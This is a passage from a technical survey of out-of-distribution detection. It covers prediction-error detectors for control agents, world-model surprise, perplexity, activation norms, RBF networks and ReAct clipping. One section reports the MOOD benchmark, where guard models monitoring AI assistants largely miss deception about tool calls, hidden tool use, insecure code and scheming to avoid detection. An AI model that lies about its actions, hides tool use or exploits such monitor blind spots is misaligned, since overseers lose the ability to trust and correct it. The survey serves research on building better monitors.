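In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early set of tests for prediction error in control, using seven simulated tasks that included Cartpole and several walking robots. For each task, they recorded 10,000 normal trajectories as ID data and 1,000 trajectories for each type of fault, with the fault starting at a random time. Four faults affected the sensors: random noise, a dead sensor, a wrong calibration and a slowly growing error. The other four changed the physics through wind from either side, altered gravity or altered body parts. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that made the agent crash at once, since a crash is easy to detect.

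Their score averages the absolute error over all the samples from an ensemble of five models, whereas PEDM keeps only the smallest error. In the cart example, this average is about 0.08 for the working motor, 0.5 for the weak motor and 1.4 for the unfamiliar position, so it rises in both unusual cases. However, ordinary randomness also raises it.

Danesh and Fern also compared predictions made 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. The average AUROCs were similar, but the longer horizons helped detect the slowly growing sensor error, which has little effect within one step. A detector that predicts 20 steps ahead must wait at least 20 steps to compare a prediction with its outcome.

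Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM in 2023. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues report in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that PEDM tied with Danesh and Fern's best detector on Danesh and Fern's tests, and beat it on almost all of a new set of tests in which the physics changed. But most of these tests used faults that were either constant or independently random at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dust on a camera lens, by contrast, causes similar errors in one frame after another.

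They therefore trained agents with uncorrelated noise, which served as the ID condition. At a random moment, each noise value began to depend on the value one or two steps earlier, while the overall strength of the noise stayed the same. The steps after that moment were the OOD data.

In the simplest version, where the observations were pure noise, PEDM performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation. A model trained on uncorrelated noise with an average of zero can do no better than predict zero. With that prediction, uncorrelated noise values of 1, −1, 1, −1 and correlated values of 1, 1, −1, −1 both give a squared error of 1 at every step. The sequences differ only in the order of their values, which a score computed separately for each step cannot detect.

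When Nasvytis and colleagues added the noise to the sensor readings of three control tasks, PEDM averaged 0.59, except on a simulated robot arm with one-step correlation, where it averaged 0.84. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over a window of ten states, including how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, then measures how easily those statistics can be separated from the training data. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on pure noise and beat PEDM in most of the other tests with correlated noise.

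The results reversed for severe faults of the older kind. On five severe faults in Cartpole, such as extra force or a changed body mass, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. On minor versions of the same faults, DEXTER scored 0.72 to 0.76 and beat PEDM on all but one. A severe fault makes the error in a single prediction large enough to stand out, but a minor one may only show up as a pattern over several steps.

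### Nine faults on a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The state consists of eight numbers that give the spacecraft's position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers fitted every detector to 30 clean trajectories from one trained agent, which were the ID data. For each of nine faults, they collected 20 trajectories of up to 500 steps. The fault began at step 166, and they counted every step from then on as OOD.

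They added five of the faults to recordings of normal flights. They introduced the other four during live simulation, so the agent reacted to the altered physics or engine.

| Fault | How Mittag and colleagues introduced it | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sensor noise | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor values dropping to zero | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 |
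| Sensor values shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift of all sensor values | Recording | Density estimate | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine command | Live | Density estimate | 0.919 |
| Larger movements at every step | Live | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift towards larger movements | Live | PEDM | 0.869 |

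The near-perfect result on Gaussian noise came from a detector that uses statistics over a sliding window rather than prediction error. PEDM was the best detector for the subtler faults, with AUROCs from 0.636 to 0.927.

An observation delay is hard to detect because each delayed state and the one that follows it are real states from a normal flight, and only the recorded action is wrong. If the delay is ten steps, PEDM predicts the state from nine steps ago using the state from ten steps ago and the current action. When the current action is the same as the one taken ten steps ago, the prediction is as accurate as it would be without a delay.

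The fault that depends on the main engine (the benchmark calls it "action-conditioned") is hard to detect partly because Mittag and colleagues labelled every step after 166 as OOD, although the physics was abnormal only when the main engine fired. If it fired on a quarter of those steps, a detector that ranked that quarter perfectly and scored the rest at chance level would have an AUROC of only $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$. PEDM's score of 0.636 may therefore reflect how rarely the agent encountered the altered physics more than how well PEDM can detect it.

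In a separate test, Mittag and colleagues varied the strength of the fault that enlarges every movement. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 120% larger.

Across all nine faults, PEDM had the highest average AUROC but the longest average delay before an alarm:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
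| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM was slow to raise alarms because its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. Many faulty steps scored higher than typical clean ones but did not exceed that threshold. On the fault tied to the main engine, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 trajectories. Mittag and colleagues recorded such misses as a delay of 334 steps, the longest possible. For larger movements at every step, the time-series detector had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but took 27 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 297.

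### Comparing scores from the same timesteps

The AUROCs above depend on which clean steps serve as the comparison. Using the steps before the fault in each trajectory can inflate the AUROC, because a normal flight also changes as the lander descends. For example, if the fault starts at step 166, a detector that always gives scores of 1 before that step and 2 afterwards would get an AUROC of 1, even though it does not respond to the fault.

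Mittag and colleagues tested for this by pretending a fault began at step 166 of clean flights. No detector should have done better than chance, but PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly a trajectory separates from the most similar trajectory in the training data, and it evidently rises late in a normal flight.

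They therefore compared each faulty flight with a clean flight that had the same random seed, using only steps after 166 in both flights. In the simple example, this would compare 2s with 2s, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. The AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent success came from when the measurements were taken. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

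Even when the timesteps match, a live fault puts the lander on a different path from its clean counterpart, and a detector may respond to that path rather than to the fault itself. With the engine stuck, the lander soon reached states it rarely visited in normal flight. This probably explains why a density estimate, which measures how common a state was in the training data, was best at detecting that fault. PEDM was also at a disadvantage on this fault because it received the action the agent commanded, not the one the engine carried out. These results come from one agent in one simulated task, so the ranking could differ with other agents or tasks.

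### Surprise in world models

A world model learns a compressed description of an agent's surroundings and predicts how that description will change. Predicting every pixel of the next camera frame would be wasteful, since much of the frame has no bearing on what the agent should do. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used the prediction errors of DreamerV3, a popular world model, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*.

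DreamerV3 keeps a summary $h_t$ of past observations and actions. From this it computes a distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ over possible descriptions $z_t$ of the present moment. It then receives the observation $x_t$ and computes an updated distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

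$$S_t = \sum_{z} q(z \mid h_t, x_t) \log \frac{q(z \mid h_t, x_t)}{p(z \mid h_t)} .$$

Suppose there are only two descriptions, "road clear" and "road blocked", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before it receives the next image. The surprise is 0 if the image leaves those probabilities unchanged and about 1.76 if it reverses them.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rose with the intensity of the noise in two sets of simulations, the driving simulator CARLA and the robot-navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium. When surprise was unusually high, their driving agent looked for the combination of sensors that produced the least surprise and ignored the rest. With up to five sensors failing in CARLA, this agent generally earned more reward than agents without the mechanism. However, every agent did worse when the failing sensors sent outdated images. Like the delayed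 observations on LunarLander, these images are hard to recognise as faulty because each was once correct.

The experiments measured driving performance, not detection, so there is no AUROC for surprise. At least one sensor was also always intact. Choosing the least surprising sensors is risky because a pedestrian who steps into the road is also surprising, so a sensor that misses the pedestrian would match the model's prediction better than one that detects them. For agents with a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues used reconstruction error instead of surprise and rejected images whose error was more than five standard deviations above the normal average.

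*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score for a robot arm, the squared distance between the predicted and observed latent vectors. When someone moves an object during a task, this distance should exceed a threshold. The robot then locates the object with a separate tool and continues from its own predictions until the disturbance ends. With displaced real objects, it completed 83.3% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% without the predictions. But it also completed 76.7% of real-world tasks in a stress test where it relied on predictions for every step after the first observation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the quality of the predictions rather than from detecting when to use them.

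### Perplexity

A language model's next observation is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible token a probability, and its prediction error is the negative log-likelihood of the token that came next. Perplexity averages this error over a text of $N$ tokens and takes the exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}) \right) .$$

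If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity is computed from the average log-probability of the tokens, so it hides brief anomalies. Suppose a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If five tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 2.73 in a text of 100 tokens, but only to 2.06 in a text of 1,000. Forty mildly unusual tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, would raise the perplexity of the 100-token text more, to 3.81.

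### Can perplexity help a safety classifier?

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether perplexity can help detect harmful behaviour by AI assistants. Developers often use a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations. Existing guard models were trained on so many unsafe conversations that it is difficult to find a kind of failure absent from their training data.

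Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the models with these failures as the OOD data and safe conversations of the same kind as the training set as the ID data. The failures were left out only of this later training, and the underlying language models had probably already been trained on text about many of them.

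They then added two detection scores to the guard model's score. One was the conversation's perplexity under a language model trained on the safe conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance between the conversation's activations in the guard model's last hidden layer and those of the safe training conversations. They chose the weight of the added scores without using any of the seven failures, and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of safe ID conversations.

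The results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, show the share of unsafe conversations that each combination flagged:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
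| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that recall rose from 39% to 45%. In their detailed results, it was 38.8% with the guard model alone and 45.7% with both scores, although an appendix gives 44.8% with both. These averages cover the seven unfamiliar failures and an eighth set of unsafe conversations from the training distribution, of which the guard model alone flagged 90.8%. Without the eighth set, average recall was lower but rose slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

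Perplexity alone added 4.9 percentage points to the seven-set average, and the Mahalanobis distance alone added 6.8. Together they added 7.9, so the two scores mostly helped flag the same conversations. Adding perplexity to a monitor that already used the distance gained only about one point, and it reduced recall for hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks and flattery. Feng and colleagues found unusual tokens throughout the flattering replies, but a lie about a tool call involved only a few, which the rest of the conversation diluted.

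The size of the gain also depended on the threshold and the model. When the monitor could flag only 0.5% of safe conversations, adding both scores raised the published average from 33.7% to 35.5%. With the original 1% limit and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the average rose only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they had not trained this larger model well. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor that used both scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone, at 36.7% against 36.0%.

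Neither added score measures harm, so both can flag a conversation that is merely unusual. To test this, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the guard model's training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance, false alarms fell to 7.6% and average recall did not drop. A developer can make that correction only after learning which harmless conversations the monitor is flagging.

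## Why do activations weaken on some unfamiliar inputs and grow on others?

Reconstruction and prediction errors usually require a second model. Activations cost nothing extra, because a classifier computes them for every input on the way to its output. In the layer before the logits, they form a vector $\phi(x)$, whose entries researchers call features. The feature norm is the length of this vector:

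$$\lVert \phi(x) \rVert = \sqrt{\phi_1(x)^2 + \dots + \phi_m(x)^2} .$$

The simplest detection score is the negative norm of an input's features, $S(x) = -\lVert \phi(x) \rVert$, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs only if they activate the network more weakly than familiar ones. Experiments have found both weaker and stronger activations on unfamiliar inputs. If a familiar photograph has the features (3, 4), its norm is 5 and its score is −5. An unfamiliar photograph with the features (0.6, 0.8) correctly gets a higher score, −1. But an unfamiliar photograph with the features (6, 8) scores −10, so the detector would rank it as more normal than the familiar one.

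### Reversion to a constant

The broadest evidence for weakening comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They proposed that a network's output moves towards a fixed value as its inputs become less familiar. This value is the best prediction a model could make if it had to ignore its input. For a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ and training labels $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, it is

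$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i) .$$

Kang and colleagues call it the optimal constant solution, and it depends on the loss:

| Loss | What the model outputs | Best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | A number | The average label |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and its uncertainty | The average label and the spread of all labels |

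The experiments used convolutional networks trained on seven image datasets and a transformer trained on Amazon reviews. The in-distribution (ID) data were held-out examples from the training distribution. All the out-of-distribution (OOD) data involved covariate shift, meaning that the task stayed the same but the inputs changed. Examples include corrupted photographs, sketches, clip art, blurred faces, skin lesions from patients in another country, and reviews by other customers.

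Kang and colleagues measured the degree of shift by training a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell training inputs from test inputs. Their measure is the average probability that the discriminator assigned to test inputs being from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the discriminator separates them perfectly. As this measure rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the best constant under all three losses.

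The networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave larger values for it on unfamiliar inputs, as reversion to the best constant implies. The simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller can't account for this increase, though it would fit the classifiers, because smaller logits give more even probabilities.

The discriminator can overstate a shift. If the training data contain many kinds of animal and the test data only white cats, the discriminator can easily separate the two sets, even though the model has already learned to recognise white cats. In the review experiment, Kang and colleagues kept only the OOD reviews that the model misclassified, to amplify the shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that misclassified inputs tend to receive lower confidence, so this selection alone could move the average output towards the constant.

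Reversion to the best constant prediction lowers a classifier's confidence only if that constant is uncertain. With ten equally common classes, the constant gives each class 10%. But if 95% of the training scans are healthy, the constant gives "healthy" 95%, so the model can confidently label an unfamiliar scan healthy. With a model trained on squared error, reversion is even harder to notice because the output moves towards an ordinary average value.

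Kang and colleagues used the effect to make a model abstain. Their CIFAR-10 model earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining, and it learned to predict the reward for each choice. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for naming any particular class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, which is lower than the 0 for abstaining. The model abstained more often as they added noise to the images. A standard classifier with the same options almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

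### How the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming activations $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies a nonlinear function. Multiplying by $W$ produces large outputs for activations in some directions and small or zero outputs for others.

Suppose a two-class network has the logits $z_1 = 2\phi_1$ and $z_2 = -2\phi_1$, which depend only on the first feature. A familiar input with the features (2, 0.5) gives a logit gap of 8 and a confidence of 0.9997. An unfamiliar input with the features (0.5, 2) has the same feature norm, but its logit gap is 2 and its confidence is 0.88 because most of its activation is in the second feature.

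When this loss occurs in an earlier layer, it carries forward because the weakened response becomes the next layer's input. If each layer passes on 70% as much signal for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, the unfamiliar input's signal is 24% as strong as the familiar one's after four layers. The biases are the same for every input, so they make up a larger share of the output as the signal weakens.

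Kang and colleagues tested each step on rotated handwritten digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the ratio of the average $\lVert W\phi \rVert^2$ on shifted inputs to its average on ordinary ones fell as the rotation or noise increased. The share of the activations lying along the main directions of the weight matrix also fell. When they replaced $W\phi$ with zero in a late layer, so that only biases contributed from there on, the output came close to the best constant.

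They found the same patterns in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. Smaller networks showed similar patterns with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Both normalisations are common ways of rescaling activations inside a network.

Kang and colleagues analysed mathematically why the weights might respond to so few directions. They studied deep ReLU networks without biases in their hidden layers, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Such training tends to produce weight matrices that are close to rank one. A rank-one matrix has the form $W = uv^\top$, so its response $W\phi = u(v^\top \phi)$ depends only on the part of $\phi$ along $v$. They proved that if unfamiliar inputs have little activation along such a direction in even one layer, the final output must be small.

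The proof does not show that unfamiliar inputs satisfy this condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs usually do, because training never adjusts the weights to respond to them. A related result is that when the last layer has a bias, training sets it according to the labels of the points closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the best constant if those points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

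Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. They altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits produced stronger activations than the originals in every layer, and the outputs moved away from the best constant, possibly because the method searches for changes that the weights respond to.

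The other exception arose without a deliberate attack, in a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Its activations were weaker on blurred faces but stronger on faces with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The network also gave older estimates as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A detector that flags weak activations would therefore catch the blurred faces but miss the noisy ones.

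### The ReLU theorem

Activations can also grow because the input values get larger. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence in one class approaches 100% as an input moves farther in almost any direction.

Like the ReLU autoencoders, the classifier computes a linear function plus a constant as long as no unit switches on or off. Because the network has a finite number of units, the input space divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function and constant.

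Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by an increasing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so once the ray leaves a region it cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. The logits are then $f(\alpha x) = \alpha Vx + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$, and the gap between classes $i$ and $j$ is

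$$z_i - z_j = \alpha (v_i - v_j)^\top x + (a_i - a_j) ,$$

where $v_i$ is the row of $V$ for class $i$. The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays the same. One class pulls ahead of all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues expect to hold in any normally trained network.

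In a two-class problem with the constants set to zero, a logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. At five times the distance, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995, although the input is much less like anything in the training data.

Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the overconfidence returns at larger distances. If a developer divides them by 10, the gap of 10 becomes 1 and the confidence falls to 0.73. At fifty times the original distance, however, the gap after division is 10 again.

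### Length and direction

The two results describe different changes to an input. In the last layer, ignoring the biases, the logit gap between two classes with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$z_1 - z_2 = \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert \, \lVert \phi \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the direction that separates the classes. The theorem concerns movement along a ray, which eventually lengthens $\phi$ while its direction settles. The shifts that Kang and colleagues tested mostly turned the activations away from the directions to which the weights respond.

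The table shows how the two changes combine when $\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert = 1$:

| Input | Feature norm | $\cos\theta$ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Same direction, five times the length | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | more than 0.9999 |
| Different direction, same length | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Different direction, five times the length | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
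| Different direction, shorter | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The first change of direction lowers confidence but leaves the feature norm at 5. If the features also become five times as long, most of the lost confidence returns. A detector based on confidence can therefore disagree with one based on the norm about the same input.

Images usually cannot be scaled up without limit because their pixel values are bounded. If the values run from 0 to 1, a CIFAR photograph with 3,072 values has a length of at most about 55, and multiplying it by five would push every value above 0.2 out of range. Hein and colleagues therefore say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, although a deliberate search can still find noise images that receive high-confidence predictions. The analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited length, so it does not contradict the theorem. Sensor readings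 such as distances or speeds may have no such limit.

Both effects can occur along one path away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) mapped a classifier's confidence on artificial two-class data. The classifier was trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give uncertain answers on a separate set of OOD examples. Its confidence fell at first as inputs moved away from the training data, but rose again farther out.

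How large activations can grow also depends on the normalisation inside the network. Layer normalisation rescales each input's activations using their own average and spread, so they stay bounded however far the input is from the training data. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits are then bounded too, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Confidence can still be very high. Batch normalisation uses the average and spread of the training data, so it doesn't bound the activations for inputs far from that data.

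Their remedy, PreLoad, adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features plus a bias, while ordinary logits use the features themselves. If every feature grows tenfold, an ordinary logit might rise from 10 to 100, while the squared part of the extra logit rises from 2 to 200. The extra class therefore has the largest logit for inputs far enough from the training data. But when the activations weaken, their squares shrink too, and the extra logit falls toward its bias. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train the extra class on a set of OOD examples, to detect unfamiliar images closer to the training data.

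Hein and colleagues instead trained classifiers to give every class equal probability on noise images, which they made by smoothing random or shuffled pixels. This alone left pockets of high confidence close to the noise images, so they searched near each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident and trained on that variant. The method reduced confidence on new noise images and on photographs from other datasets. The noise results are less informative than the photograph results because they generated the test noise in the same way as the training noise.

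### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) unit avoids growth by design. It stores a point $c$, its centre, and responds according to the distance $r = \lVert x - c \rVert$ between the input and that point:

$$s(x) = e^{-\beta r^2} .$$

$\beta$ sets how quickly an RBF unit's response fades with distance from its centre. With $\beta = 0.5$, the response is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.011 at 3. The response falls in every direction away from the centre, whereas a ReLU unit that stays active along a ray usually responds more strongly the farther the input moves along it.

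A traditional RBF network has one layer of these units, and its logits are weighted sums of their responses. Far from all the centres, every response is close to zero and so is every logit, which gives equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough when each training point has its own unit. For $K$ classes, every probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r_{\min}$ to the nearest training point satisfies

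$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right) ,$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, $\beta = 0.5$ and $A = 100$, all the probabilities lie between 9% and 11% at any distance above about 3.7.

A similar contrast appears in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021). A Bayesian neural network considers many sets of weights that fit the training data, and its uncertainty is the disagreement between their predictions. An infinitely wide network of this kind is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from a measure of similarity between inputs, so Henning and colleagues could compute its uncertainty exactly.

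With the RBF formula as the similarity measure, uncertainty started at the same level everywhere and fell only near the training data, which is what a detector needs. This pattern arises when initial uncertainty is uniform and similarity corresponds to distance, but neither was true of the similarity measure of a ReLU network. Finite ReLU networks gave similar results. The experiments used only low-dimensional data, but they suggest that disagreement between networks, which the ensemble detectors for control agents use as their signal, also depends on the type of unit.

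RBF networks fell out of use because researchers struggled to train them with more than one layer. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem, which affects detection. In a multi-layer network, an input far from every centre produces activations close to zero, but a unit in the next layer can have its centre near zero and so respond at close to full strength.

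Training encouraged this arrangement, in which the network placed centres near all the classes except one and represented the remaining class by zero. The network classified the training data correctly, but it also assigned any input far from that data to the remaining class with high confidence.

Khanna and colleagues prevented this by using the strongest response in each layer to limit the responses in the next. For example, if no unit in the layer before the output responds above 0.01, no class can receive a confidence above 0.0105. The second limit is slightly higher because a recovery factor of 1.05 lets later responses regain a little strength.

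The network then learned units with a tiny $\beta$, which avoid the limit by responding almost everywhere. With $\beta = 0.001$, the response at a distance of 3 is still 0.99. Khanna and colleagues therefore multiplied each hidden unit's response by $\beta$ divided by its initial value, so a unit whose $\beta$ fell from 0.5 to 0.001 would respond at only 0.002. They also trained the network to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so it can answer no to every class.

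A four-layer version classified more than 97.5% of handwritten digits correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 with either clothing images or handwritten Japanese characters as OOD inputs. Khanna and colleagues could not extend it to complex photographs because it has no convolutions, which let image networks recognise a pattern anywhere in a picture. Adding layers also made training difficult, because repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 shrinks the gradients.

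For photographs, they trained the RBF layers on features from CLIP and DINOv2, two large image networks that they left unchanged. They compared the results with maximum softmax probability and with relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an input's distance from the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. All three methods used the same features:

| Features and ID data | OOD data | Softmax | RBF layers | Relative Mahalanobis |
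|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.777 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.766 | 0.985 | 0.978 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Near | 0.678 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Far | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.963 |

The RBF layers beat softmax confidence in all 16 of Khanna and colleagues' comparisons, but relative Mahalanobis distance beat the RBF layers in 14 of them. Relative Mahalanobis distance also works with an ordinary classifier, which was often slightly more accurate than the RBF network. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP features, the ordinary classifier labelled 79.1% of images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the RBF network.

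Khanna and colleagues trained one to four layers on CLIP features for CIFAR-10. Each additional ReLU layer made softmax-based detection of unfamiliar inputs worse, while additional RBF layers improved detection slightly.

### Large activations and ReAct

An unfamiliar input can have a smaller feature norm than a familiar one and still produce a larger logit, because a feature vector with a small norm can contain a few large entries. Suppose a layer has ten units. A familiar input gives all of them a value of 1, so its feature norm is 3.16. An unfamiliar input gives one unit a value of 2.5 and the other nine 0.2, so its norm is 2.57. If a class has a weight of 1 on the first unit and 0.1 on each of the others, its logit is 1.9 for the familiar input and 2.68 for the unfamiliar one.

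*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found such uneven activations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On in-distribution photographs, the units in the layer before the logits had nearly the same average activation. On photographs of species absent from ImageNet, the averages varied widely from unit to unit, and some were very high.

ReAct replaces every activation above a limit $c$ with $c$ itself:

$$\bar{\phi}_i(x) = \min(\phi_i(x), c) .$$

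With a limit of 1 in the ten-unit example, the familiar logit stays at 1.9 and the unfamiliar one falls from 2.68 to 1.18. Clipping removes the large values that concealed the weak ones. Sun and colleagues then computed a detection score from the new logits, usually the energy score:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k} .$$

This score is low when at least one logit is large, so the reduced logits of unfamiliar inputs make them easier to detect.

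They tested four sets of photographs with classes absent from ImageNet, covering species, two collections of scenes, and textures. The average FPR95 of the energy score fell from 58.4% to 31.4%. The improvement was much larger for species, from 55.7% to 20.4%, than for textures, from 53.7% to 47.3%. Sun and colleagues set the limit at a chosen percentile of the activations on ID data, and the results depended strongly on that choice:

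| Percentile | Limit | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | None | 58.4% | 0.862 | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 0.905 | 75.1% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 0.930 | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 0.895 | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 0.741 | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 0.576 | 1.2% |

As the clipping threshold drops below the 90th percentile, clipping also removes more of the signal from familiar inputs, and at the 65th percentile it makes detection worse than no clipping. A system can avoid losing classification accuracy by using clipped activations for detection and the original ones for classification.

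Sun and colleagues trace the large activations partly to batch normalisation, which subtracts a unit's average on the training data and divides by its standard deviation there. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, unfamiliar images that produce values around 3 end up around 4 after normalisation, or four standard deviations above the training average. When Sun and colleagues used the average and standard deviation of the OOD images instead, the uneven pattern disappeared and the AUROC on species rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct. A deployed detector could not do this because it would need a batch of inputs already known to be OOD.

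Batch normalisation cannot be the only cause, since networks that used group or weight normalisation instead also had uneven activations on OOD images. ReAct improved detection on these networks too, lowering the average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalisation and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalisation.

The findings may differ partly because these experiments tested semantic shift, whereas Kang and colleagues tested covariate shift. A new species, for example, may share a distinctive shape or texture with an ImageNet class and strongly activate a few units that respond to it. The difference may also come partly from measurement, since Kang and colleagues examined the strength of a layer's whole response and these experiments examined the activations of individual units.

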